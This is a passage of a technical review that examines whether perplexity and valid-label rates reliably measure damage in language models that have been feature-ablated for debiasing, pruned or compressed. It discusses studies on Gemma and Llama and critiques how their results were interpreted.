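The repetitive text scored best and a grammatical question scored worst. The question is short, so the unexpected word "carrot" has a large effect on the average. A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. The ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, so repetition lowers it.

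The fluency ratings seem reasonable because the researchers rated about 1,200 continuations without knowing which method had produced them, and their scores matched the judge's exactly in 85% of cases. The zero correlation is harder to interpret because it mixes ordinary models with instruction-tuned ones, whose answers were fluent but shorter and richer in vocabulary, which raises perplexity. Perplexity might track fluency better when comparing one model before and after an edit. The researchers suggest that perplexity may still suit comparisons between models, but their correlation gives this little support because it compares averages for different models and methods.

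Work on diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many tokens at once, shows how far repetition can lower the score. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to score 512 human-written web texts, which had an output perplexity of 15.14. When they filled each text by repeating its own opening, the perplexity fell to 4.63, because the passage had already appeared once and the scoring model could predict the second copy. Franca and Tong wrote a program that only cycles through the 400 most common tokens, beginning ", the. to of and a in". Its output had a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for a trained diffusion model.

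Adding another score doesn't necessarily help. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that if two scores each grade outputs one at a time and average the grades, a generator that produces only one or two different outputs can achieve any of the best possible combinations of the two scores. The valid label rate also grades one answer at a time. A model that labels every name Male has a perfect valid label rate and may have a low output perplexity, and only a comparison with the correct labels would expose it.

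### A wrong answer with almost perfect perplexity

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a limit on how well perplexity can indicate correctness. In their task, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and a stop symbol, then has to copy the string. The researchers measure the probability that the model gives to each correct bit, so this is the tested model's perplexity on the right answer. This measure is related to held-out perplexity and involves no separate scoring model.

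The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, and its method of encoding token positions is "compact", a mathematical condition that most current methods meet.
- The model always writes the most probable bit, and its probabilities never fall below some tiny positive number.
- There is an endless string $\alpha$ whose every opening stretch the model copies correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is less than one half.

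Then for any small $\epsilon > 0$ and every sufficiently large length $N$, there is a string $\beta_N$ that the model copies wrongly even though

$$\ln(\text{perplexity on } \beta_N) < -\ln(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$$

If the model is completely certain about $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is 0 and the perplexity on these failures approaches 1, the best possible value.

The proof takes the first $N$ bits of $\alpha$ and flips one of them to make $\beta_N$. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues shows that, in a long enough input, changing one bit barely changes the model's output probabilities. The model therefore outputs the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. That error produces a large loss on one bit, but perplexity averages the log loss over all $N$ bits. If the model gives 0.99 to each of 999 correct bits and 0.01 to the flipped one, its perplexity is 1.015, compared with 1.010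 for a perfect copy.

For a label of a few tokens, this averaging hides little. If three tokens have probability 0.99 and one has 0.01, perplexity is 3.19, and the mistake is obvious. In a held-out test with thousands of tokens, the average may hardly move if an edit damages only the few tokens where a model has to choose a label. The theorem doesn't show how common such failures are, since it guarantees only that one exists at each sufficient length, and it isn't about fluency. In tests with Google's Gemma 3 4B, the perplexities for a string of zeros and for the same string ending in a 1 converged as the strings grew, although the results were noisy because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

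The same paper shows that perplexity can prefer the less accurate of two classifiers. Suppose a model chooses between two labels, is right with frequency $a$, and always gives its chosen label a probability of $1-\gamma$. Then

$$\ln(\text{perplexity}) = -a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma$$

A model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has a perplexity of 1.65. One that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident has a perplexity of 2.00, because each confident mistake raises perplexity so much. An edit can therefore change perplexity by changing a model's confidence, even if every label stays the same.

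Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model to tell whether strings of up to 16 bits contain an odd number of 1s, and tested versions saved throughout training. On new strings of similar length, lower perplexity went with better F1 (a correlation of -0.94). On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. Held-out perplexity is least reliable as a guide to accuracy when the test differs from the training data.

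### Formal and functional competence

Fluency and usefulness are separate abilities in people too. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language to do things in the world. Choosing "the dogs are asleep" over "the dogs is asleep" takes formal competence. Functional competence draws on reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. The distinction is based partly on people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language but can still do arithmetic and play chess. It doesn't depend on the paper's examples of functional failure, such as GPT-3's trouble with three-digit addition, which are long out of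 date.

Perplexity is closer to formal competence, but it mixes the two. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a sentence $s$ as a sum over the messages $m$ it might express and over whether the writer expressed the message grammatically ($g=1$) or not ($g=0$):

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

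The last factor is unrelated to grammar. "Cordelia went to the store" is less probable than "He went to the store" because writers mention Cordelia less often. An unlikely message can even lower a sentence's probability more than a grammatical error does. For example, GPT-2 gives the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge".

When Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from several datasets, probability separated them poorly, even with several corrections for length and word frequency. In the best case, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The average log probability per token, which is perplexity in another form, was among the better measures. So perplexity carries information about grammar, but high perplexity on a list of unusual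 names isn't evidence of bad grammar.

Following a label format uses both functional and formal competence. Doing what someone asks is a way of using language to achieve a goal, although Mahowald and colleagues don't list it among their functional skills. Writing "Female" in the right place also takes some formal skill. A fall in the valid label rate can therefore come from damage to either kind of competence.

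It is also uncertain whether formal and functional language abilities are separate inside a language model, as they are in the brain. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for the circuits behind ten tasks in five models. A circuit is a small part of the model that can do the task when the rest is switched off. Formal and functional circuits overlapped little, but formal circuits also overlapped little with one another, so there was no single "language region". However, circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than functional ones. This partial separation makes it plausible that an edit could harm one ability and spare the other, but it isn't enough to predict which ability would be harmed.

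### Grammar tests, repetition detectors and judges

Grammar tests can control for what a sentence says by comparing two sentences that mean nearly the same thing. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built the best-known test of this kind, *BLiMP*, from 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The evaluator adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each sentence, and the model passes if the correct sentence has the higher total. Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, while individual people agreed with the intended answers 88.6% of the time and the majority vote of 20 people agreed 96.4% of the time.

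BLiMP suits an edited model because it needs no instructions. Even if a model never outputs a label when asked, BLiMP can test whether it assigns higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. Software generates the sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the sentences for their uniform structure and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that some sentences are implausible, but argued that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so a difference in probability still reflects the grammar.

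It is less clear whether models pass for the right reason. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the perplexity difference came from the words that decide which sentence is correct. In two BLiMP tasks, those words accounted for at most half of the difference. However, the paper embedded the sentences in longer prompts, so the result may not apply to BLiMP's usual scoring. BLiMP also measures which sentences a model prefers, not what it writes, so a model could pass and still produce endless repetition.

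Repetition detectors measure that fault directly. Besides the type-token ratio, researchers count repeated four-word sequences or calculate unigram entropy, which is high when a text uses many different words evenly. These measures catch "carrots are carrot", but Franca and Tong's cycle of 400 common tokens had a higher unigram entropy than real text. They also work poorly on labels. *RangeSWA* gives any text under four words a repetition score of zero, so a one-word label always passes. A correct list of eight names labelled Male or Female must repeat the labels, so it has at most ten different words among 16 and a type-token ratio of no more than 0.63.

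A language model or a person can judge fluency more flexibly. The judge in the conditioning study was told to ignore relevance and completeness, and to give 0 to text that was incomprehensible or repetitive. This kind of judging comes closest to what most people mean by fluency, but it takes far more resources than counting words, and the judge needs checking against human ratings. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* uses a less demanding method, a small classifier trained on sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or not. Neither method is much use on a list of names and labels, which has no sentences to judge. To find out whether an edit has harmed a model's writing, the evaluator should also ask it for ordinary prose.

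### The case for perplexity

Perplexity remains popular because it is simple and takes little compute, as *Generative Frontiers* (2026) explains. A scoring model can process a whole text in a single pass, and nobody has to label anything. It is therefore practical to check hundreds of edited versions of a model and use human readers only for the suspicious ones. According to *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), lower output perplexity also tends to go with higher perceived fluency. The conditioning study's zero correlation shows that this doesn't always hold, particularly where repetition is common.

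Perplexity also detects severe damage well if the evaluator looks for changes in both directions. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection*, real web text has a perplexity of 25.4 under GPT-2, while highly repetitive text scores far lower and near-random text far higher. An evaluator who treats every drop in perplexity as an improvement will therefore miss a model that has become repetitive. It is safer to record the original model's perplexity on the same prompts and read some of the edited model's outputs whenever its perplexity is far above or below the original's.

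## What did the debiasing experiment that paired the two scores find?

Shan and Mueller tested whether they could remove stereotypes from a language model without also removing its ability to recognise demographic groups. They switched off selected features inside Gemma-2-9B, an instruction-tuned Google model, and looked at how its labels changed. To check that the edited model still worked, they measured its valid label rate and its output perplexity. The two measures often gave conflicting results. When the model assigned races to professions, about a quarter of its labels were invalid but perplexity hardly moved. Nearly all its labels were valid when it assigned genders to professions, but perplexity rose by more than a third.

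### Five labelling tasks

Each prompt lists eight names or eight professions and asks the model to label every one. The researchers adapted the wording from a word-association test in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In two of the tasks, the model labels names, by race (Black, White, Asian or Hispanic) in one and by gender (Male or Female) in the other. These names have reference labels, so the researchers could compute accuracy. Before any ablation, the model's labels matched the reference labels for 94.9% of names on race and 87.3% on gender.

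The other three tasks use professions such as nurse, engineer and janitor, which the model labels by race, gender or education level. An engineer has no correct race, so the researchers treat a consistent preference for one label as bias. For each profession, they compare the share of labels in each category, $P(c)$, with a reference share, $R(c)$:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_{c} P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

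The reference is an even split for race and gender, and US government statistics for education. A score of 0 means the labels match the reference. The published scores imply base-2 logarithms, so the maximum is 2 for race and 1 for gender.

The profession tasks are small. Each task has eight prompts for each of the 41 professions, or 328 labels in total, so each profession's bias score is based on at most eight labels.

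The researchers ran every task in two formats. In the label-last format, which they call Demo-R, the model writes "nurse - Female". In the label-first format, Demo-L, it writes "Female - nurse".

### Sparse autoencoder features

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. One number in the list often responds to several unrelated features. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), one hypothesis is that models store more features than the list has numbers by representing them as overlapping directions.

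A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these directions. Shan and Mueller took theirs from a public collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, the autoencoder computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

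Each entry of $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The function $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero. Training penalises both the error in the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the use of each feature, so only a few of the autoencoder's many thousands of features are active at once. To ablate a feature, the researcher sets its entry to zero and lets the model continue from the changed vector.

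Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the real activations with the imperfect reconstruction makes the model's predictions slightly worse. Shan and Mueller don't say whether their baseline includes this effect. Autoencoders may also be unnecessary, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that some of a model's ordinary neurons form an equally sparse set of features.

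Shan and Mueller compared four ways of choosing what to ablate:

- **Attribution** takes the 100 features per layer with the largest estimated effect on the probability of the first token after the dash.
- **Correlation** takes the 100 per layer whose activity most closely tracks a demographic category.
- **Intersection** takes only the features on both lists.
- **Non-overlap** takes the attribution features that are not on the correlation list.

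Many of the features didn't look demographic. The researchers describe five from the attribution list that responded to things like dates, scientific terms and programming syntax.

### The two formulas

For each output, a program extracts pairs of an item $i$ and a label $d$. With $\mathcal{L}$ as the label set for the task,

$$\text{validity}_{\text{sample}} = \frac{|\{(i,d) : d \in \mathcal{L}\}|}{|\text{all pairs}|}$$

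The researchers average this over all outputs. For perplexity, GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, scores the whole output, including any stray punctuation. They report the percentage change from the unablated model:

$$\Delta\text{PPL}\% = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{baseline}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{baseline}}} \times 100$$

The paper calculates perplexity "across all valid samples" without defining a valid sample. If outputs with no usable labels don't count as valid, the average leaves out some of the most damaged text.

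### Results by task and by method

The first table averages over the four ablation methods.

| Task | Validity, label last | Perplexity change, label last | Validity, label first | Perplexity change, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-Name | 98.8% | +24.27% | 100% | +25.41% |
| Gender-Profession | 98.1% | +36.15% | 100% | +30.49% |
| Education-Profession | 95.9% | +18.2% | 94% | -12.31% |
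| Race-Name | 93.4% | -6.43% | 96% | -26.86% |
| Race-Profession | 73.6% | +1.81% | 96% | -24.60% |

In the label-last format, Race-Profession has by far the lowest validity and almost no change in perplexity. Gender-Profession has the largest rise in perplexity and a validity of 98.1%. Someone who checked only perplexity would have worried about the gender task and missed the low validity on the race task. Across these five tasks, validity tends to be higher where perplexity rises more, whereas it should be lowest there if both scores measured one general kind of damage.

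The second table averages over tasks instead.

| Ablation method | Validity, label last | Perplexity change, label last | Validity, label first | Perplexity change, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 92.5% | +29.99% | 95.6% | -11.14% |
| Non-overlap | 93.6% | +29.16% | 95.3% | -3.23% |
| Correlation | 95.6% | +4.06% | 99.6% | +0.22% |
| Intersection | 92.4% | -0.39% | 99.7% | +7.33% |

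Here too, attribution and intersection have almost the same label-last validity, but their perplexity changes differ by 30 percentage points. Some individual effects are larger than the averages. Ablating attribution features raised perplexity by 70.5% for Gender-Profession and 31.0% for Education-Profession, but by only 3.4% for Race-Name.

The two methods may also have been compared at different edit strengths. The intersection list can't be longer than the attribution list, so ablating it may be a smaller edit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show how much this can matter. They edited fixed groups of features in Gemma and Llama models, calculated each feature's strength in different ways, and then rescaled the edits to make them comparable. In one test, the reference edit switched the model's preferred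 answer on 175 of 304 inputs. Another edit lost 11 of those switches when matched to the reference by size, but none when matched by effect on the model's output. Shan and Mueller didn't match their ablations in either way, so we can't tell from their table whether intersection features matter less for clean output or whether the researchers just removed fewer of them.

It is also unclear whether each task row refers to the task that supplied the ablated features or the task the model was tested on, which can differ. The 73.6% could therefore be the validity of race labels for professions, or the validity after ablating features found with that task. The paper's discussion doesn't settle this. It gives a 6.1% reduction in bias for Gender-Profession attribution, but the detailed results give that figure for features from Gender-Name and 3.5% for features from Gender-Profession.

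### When the label comes first

In the label-first format, perplexity fell for three of the five tasks, including a 49.8% drop for Race-Name attribution. Shan and Mueller call these changes improvements in fluency, but all the race ablations in this format substantially reduced accuracy on names and increased racial bias in the profession task. The lower perplexity may instead come from repetition, because GPT-2 would easily predict the text of a model that kept writing the same race at the start of each line.

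Validity was high in the label-first format, at 94% or more for every task. The position of the edit may explain why. The edit zeroes the features at the last token before the dash. In the label-last format, that token is the end of the name or profession, and the model still has to write the label. In the label-first format, the token is part of the label, so the model has already chosen that line's label when the edit takes effect, and only the labels on later lines can change.

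### The missing baseline

The validity tables don't include the unablated model, so they can't show how many of the invalid labels the ablation caused. For Race-Profession, the missing figure can be worked out from an appendix comparing several models. There, Shan and Mueller report the race labels that unablated Gemma-2-9B gave across professions in the label-last format: 28.0% White, 26.8% Black, 18.6% Asian and 26.5% Hispanic. Counts of 92, 88, 61 and 87 reproduce all four percentages and add up to 328, the number of labels requested. No other total between 230 and 328 fits the rounded figures. The percentages for gender and education also fit a total of 328.

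This strongly suggests that every label was valid before the ablation. If the 73.6% describes the same task, the ablation reduced validity by about 26 percentage points. The same calculation doesn't give a baseline for the name tasks, because the paper reports their accuracy but not their distribution of labels.

The formula may still understate the damage because it ignores any profession that the model skips. Shan and Mueller also report a measure called count instability, which can detect such losses. It is the share of professions whose number of usable labels changed by more than 25% after ablation. For a profession that started with eight usable labels, that means a change of at least three.

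Count instability was 21.0% for intersection and 16.1% for correlation, but only 2.0% to 2.4% for attribution and non-overlap. Correlation had the second-highest count instability even though it had the highest label-last validity of the four methods. Skipped or unreadable lines would produce this combination, as would invalid labels clustered in a few professions, and the published averages can't distinguish between the two explanations. Perplexity barely changed for intersection and correlation, so it didn't reveal the instability either.

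### Semantic correctness or instruction following?

Shan and Mueller describe the valid label rate as a measure of "semantic correctness", meaning that the model can still retrieve the demographic categories, and they use perplexity to detect noisy formatting. One could instead treat the valid label rate as a measure of instruction following and perplexity as a measure of fluency. In their interpretation, a valid label rate of 73.6% means that the model has lost some of its knowledge of racial categories, whereas in the alternative it means that the model has become worse at doing what the prompt asks.

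Lost knowledge is a poor explanation, because a model that had lost its knowledge of the categories should also have failed in three cases where this one did well. Race-Name uses the same four labels as Race-Profession, yet its validity was 93.4%. After the researchers ablated the attribution features from Race-Profession, the model still gave 94.3% of names the expected race. Race-Profession itself had a validity of 96% when the label came first.

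A general failure to follow instructions doesn't explain the results well either. The two race tasks have the same instructions and format, and differ only in whether the items are names or professions. If the model had stopped following the format, its labels for names should have worsened about as much as its labels for professions. The problem seems more specific to assigning races to professions. For example, the edited model may have started to answer "Unknown" or "None", the researchers' two examples of responses they filtered out.

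This argument assumes that the task rows refer to the tested task. If they refer to the task the features came from, the low score may mean that the Race-Profession features help the model write labels of any kind. There is some evidence for this: ablating the correlation features from Race-Profession cut race accuracy on names from 94.9% to 81.1%, the largest drop in the label-last results. If the scoring program counted invalid labels as wrong, part of that drop could be a format failure rather than a loss of recognition.

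A smaller model in the same paper shows that the format can fail while the knowledge survives. When Shan and Mueller asked unablated Gemma-2-2B to put the label first, it put the word first, and they report that it did so every time. In the label-last format, the same model gave 80.8% of names the expected gender. A program that expected labels first would read "Asmita - Female" as an item called Female with the label Asmita, and would score it as invalid. The model knew the categories but ignored the requested order. (The paper's accuracy table still credits the model with 12% to 37% correct in this format, which is hard to reconcile with a failure on every output.)

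The evidence favours the researchers' interpretation that the rise in perplexity reflects noisy formatting rather than damaged English. Their edit acts on the token just before the dash, so one would expect it to damage the separator. They also tested the ablated models on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences that test whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Ablating the Gender-Profession attribution features, which raised perplexity by 70.5% in the labelling experiment, raised Winogender accuracy from 78.5% to 81.4%. A model with badly damaged English would be unlikely to improve on this test. However, Winogender measures comprehension rather than writing, and a direct count of malformed lines would have been better evidence of noisy formatting than perplexity.

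The high perplexity doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that Gemma produces labels "with reduced confidence", because the probabilities came from GPT-2 Large, not from Gemma.

### How filtering can change the bias score

Shan and Mueller remove invalid and ambiguous labels before computing bias. In the Race-Profession task, this can change the score even if every remaining label stays the same. For example, the unablated model might label "engineer" eight times, and the ablated model might replace some of those labels with "Unknown".

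| Labels left for "engineer" | KL score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 White, 1 Black, 1 Asian (before ablation) | 0.94 | |
| 2 White, 1 Black, 1 Asian (four White labels become "Unknown") | 0.50 | -47% |
| 6 White (the Black and Asian labels become "Unknown") | 2.00 | +113% |

Filtering can therefore make an ablation look like a success or a failure, depending on which labels disappear. Losing labels at random tends to raise the score, because a small sample looks more uneven than a large one. A model that chose among the four races at random would average 0.32 with eight labels per profession, 0.44 with six and 0.68 with four. With one label left, the score is always 2, the maximum.

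The filter also hides some reductions in stereotyping. If someone asks for an engineer's race without giving other information, "Unknown" is a sensible answer. In a standard bias test that Bai and colleagues ran on GPT-4, "not enough info" was the correct response to ambiguous questions, and GPT-4 chose it 98% of the time. Shan and Mueller's prompt doesn't allow "Unknown", so it counts as a format failure. A model that switches from "White" to "Unknown" has become both less stereotyped and less compliant, but a validity score alone records only the loss of compliance.

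These effects cast less doubt on the most prominent success, attribution ablation with Race-Name features, which reduced the Race-Profession bias score from 0.910 to 0.599 (34.2%). Losing labels at random would have raised the score, so filtering could explain the reduction only if White labels, or whichever label was most common for each profession, disappeared more often than the rest. Attribution also had low count instability, which makes large losses less likely. The reduction is therefore probably real, at least in the labels the model writes, but it doesn't show that the model's internal associations are gone. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found that demographic details changed how Gemma-2-9B internally represented a person's expertise, even where they detected no difference in the model's hiring decisions.

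The intersection result is much less secure. Ablating the Race-Name features on both lists raised the bias score from 0.910 to 1.784, close to the maximum of 2. Shan and Mueller suggest that these features may be especially important for the model's stability. But intersection also had the highest count instability, and a profession with only one or two labels left will often score near 2 whatever the model's preferences. It is also odd that ablating the whole attribution list reduced bias, since that list includes all the intersection features along with others. Publishing the raw label counts for each profession, with "Unknown" and missing answers listed separately, would show how much of the increase came from lost labels.

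## Does instruction following fail before language ability when a model is damaged?

Instruction following failed before language ability in a pruning experiment published in October 2026. A Llama model lost almost half of its instruction-following score early on, and its language-modelling scores declined last. Other kinds of damage impair reasoning first and leave both instruction following and perplexity nearly intact. The way the tests are scored may also partly explain the order seen under pruning.

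Shan and Mueller compared a model before and after switching off chosen features. In compression studies, researchers can increase the damage in steps and see which ability fails first.

### Pruning a model in steps

Pruning shrinks a model by removing parts of it. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, removed whole attention heads, which move information between tokens, and whole channels of the layers that process each token separately. To choose which ones to remove, they ran the model on a small sample of text, called calibration text, and estimated how much its next-token loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if they set a weight $w$ to zero:

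$$I_w \approx \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\, w\right|$$

They added up these estimates for all the weights in a head or channel and removed the ones with the lowest totals.

The researchers pruned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at ratios from 0.1 to 0.7 and ran three groups of tests on each version:

- **Instruction following:** IFEval and JSONSchemaBench.
- **Knowledge and reasoning:** nine question-answering tests, including MMLU and ARC.
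- **Language modelling:** the BLiMP grammar test, and perplexity on two collections of human-written text.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which has about 500 prompts containing instructions that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) has 10,000 real-world schemas, each of which specifies the required structure of an output in JSON, a common data format.

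At 30% pruning, the IFEval score fell from 0.74 to 0.41, and the model largely stopped producing JSON that fitted the schema. Knowledge and reasoning declined roughly linearly and kept more than half of their original accuracy at 50% pruning. Language modelling declined last. Salim and colleagues conclude that perplexity does not reliably measure the quality of compressed models, because it measures how likely the tokens are, not whether the model's own output is coherent.

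The pruning rule may help explain why language modelling lasted longest. It keeps the parts that matter most for predicting the next token, which is what perplexity measures. A rule based on another loss might protect a different ability.

### Wrong answers and broken answers

A pruned model can fail a question by giving a coherent wrong answer or by producing text that isn't an answer at all. To separate these cases, Salim and colleagues sorted the outputs for GSM8K, the school math test, into correct, wrong but coherent, and degenerate. An output counts as degenerate if it meets either of two conditions:

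- The compression program zlib shrinks it to less than 30% of its original size, which indicates heavy repetition.
- Its most frequent three-word sequence covers more than half of the text.

The researchers set both thresholds by looking at the unpruned model, which gave degenerate output on 0.3% of GSM8K items. At 50% pruning, the figure was 27%. Degenerate outputs also grew from 7% to 30% of all failures. (The 7% presumably describes a lightly pruned model, since 0.3% of items would be only about 1% of the unpruned model's failures.)

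The detector checks only for repetition, so it misses incoherent text that isn't repetitive. It also flags good answers that are repetitive by design. On IFEval, it marked 9.2% of the unpruned model's responses as degenerate, because lists and JSON compress well. A correct list of names and labels could trigger it for the same reason.

Salim and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that much of the lost accuracy is a failure of form, not a loss of knowledge, but their numbers support a weaker claim. If 30% of the failures at 50% pruning were degenerate, the other 70% were coherent answers scored as wrong. Some of those may have been correct answers that the scoring program misread, because it used a flexible rule that searches the output for a number. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, warn that such a rule can pick up a later or irrelevant number. Even so, the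 sorting doesn't show that most of the failures were failures of form.

A model can also produce degenerate output while still following the required format. In the paper's example, the unpruned model works out a person's age and ends with "#### 32", where the four hash signs mark the final answer in GSM8K. The model pruned by 50% writes the same absurd chain of additions twice and ends with "#### 9". Its output is incoherent, but it kept the answer format, so a parser would find a valid number. This is closer to a fluency failure, though held-out perplexity can miss it.

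A retraining experiment in the same paper casts further doubt on the idea that instruction following was the main obstacle. After pruning, the researchers trained some models on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. This raised IFEval from 0.377 to 0.474 in the version pruned by 40% using math problems as calibration text, but GSM8K stayed at 0.37. In the version pruned by 50%, IFEval rose from 0.309 to 0.403 and GSM8K fell from 0.196 to 0.177. If the models had failed math problems mainly because they couldn't follow the prompt, the training should have raised both scores. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so small differences could be noise, but GSM8K didn't improve in either version, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation.

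### The calibration text can change the order

The researchers also pruned models using different calibration texts. The table shows the results of calibrating on math problems from GSM8K's training set and on BookCorpus, a collection of books. The knowledge score is the average for MMLU and the two parts of ARC. The paper doesn't say which of its two Llama models these figures describe.

| Calibration text | Share pruned | GSM8K | Knowledge | IFEval |
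|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | 0% | 0.723 | 0.545 | 0.764 |
| Math problems | 10% | 0.708 | 0.511 | 0.709 |
| Math problems | 30% | 0.506 | 0.399 | 0.546 |
| Math problems | 50% | 0.196 | 0.295 | 0.309 |
| Books | 10% | 0.187 | 0.505 | 0.702 |
| Books | 30% | 0.042 | 0.368 | 0.532 |
| Books | 50% | 0.015 | 0.283 | 0.281 |

When the calibration text was books, math collapsed before instruction following. Removing 10% of the structure cut the math score (GSM8K) from 0.723 to 0.187, while the instruction-following score (IFEval) only fell from 0.764 to 0.702. When the calibration text was math problems, GSM8K hardly changed at 10% and IFEval fell slightly more. So "instruction-following collapses first" doesn't hold for every model even in the paper that reports it.

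The calibration text barely affected IFEval results. Scores were similar in both sets of models, and the share of degenerate responses rose to between 50% and 70% at 50% pruning whichever text the researchers used. On GSM8K, the degenerate share at that level was 51% with books and 10% with math problems. This supports one part of the researchers' account, that pruning damages open-ended writing in a way that the calibration text does little to prevent.

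### Damage that hits reasoning first

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, damaged models differently. A weight matrix can be split into separate directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength. They deleted the strongest 1% of directions from selected matrices in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, those directions carried 37.6% of the total squared strength, so the edit was large even though it removed few directions.

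When the researchers edited both the attention and the token-processing matrices, the average score on five reasoning benchmarks fell by 27.4 points, but perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by only 0.22. As a control, they changed the same matrices by the same amount in random directions, which lowered the average reasoning score by 2.0 points and raised perplexity by 0.05. The losses therefore depended on which directions they removed, not just on the size of the change.

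The paper measures instruction following only under a narrower edit, which changed the two matrices that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. That edit lowered the reasoning average by 19.5 points in one of the paper's tables and 22.8 in another, and lowered IFEval by 3.5 points, from 71.4 to 67.9. The paper doesn't name the model behind the IFEval scores, and 71.4 would be very high for a model without instruction tuning, such as the Llama model in the main experiments. The reasoning and IFEval losses may therefore come from different models. However, the edit had a similar effect on reasoning in instruction-tuned models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 23.5 points on GSM8K under the same kind of edit.

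One way to compare interventions of different strengths is to look at cases with a similar loss on IFEval:

| Intervention | Points lost on IFEval | Points lost on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 10% pruning, math problems as calibration text | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% pruning, books as calibration text | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| Narrow spectral edit | 3.5 | 25.1 |

The two studies use different models and prompts, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Which ability fails first depends on the intervention, since a small drop in IFEval can accompany almost no loss in math or a nearly complete one.

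Shihab and colleagues also sorted 400 pairs of answers by type of error. Formatting and parsing errors stayed at 5% after the edit, while fully correct answers fell from 40% to 8%. The largest increase, from 12% to 33%, was in answers that attached a number to the wrong person or quantity. The model may have become worse at formatting as well as reasoning, because the formatting category seems to include only answers that reached the right value and then broke the parser's rules. If it does, the model misformatted 5 of every 45 right answers before the edit (11%) and 5 of every 13 after it (38%). The overall rate would then have stayed at 5% because the model reached fewer right answers that it could misformat.

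The researchers warn against concluding that the edit spared language in general. The edit cut the score from 73.6 to 61.8 on a test of long-range coreference, which requires keeping track of who or what each expression refers to. A model can still predict a text well word by word while having trouble keeping track of the people in it.

### Perplexity as a guide to compressed models

Engineers often check a compressed model by measuring its perplexity on ordinary text. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on financial tasks in *Damage Predicts Recovery*. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B Instruct in six ways. Four used quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, and two used pruning that sets individual weights to zero. The uncompressed model had a perplexity of 7.22. Losses in the table are averages, in points.

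| Method | Perplexity | Classification loss | Numerical question loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant (quantization) | 7.33 | -0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ (quantization) | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ (quantization) | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN (quantization) | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda (pruning) | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

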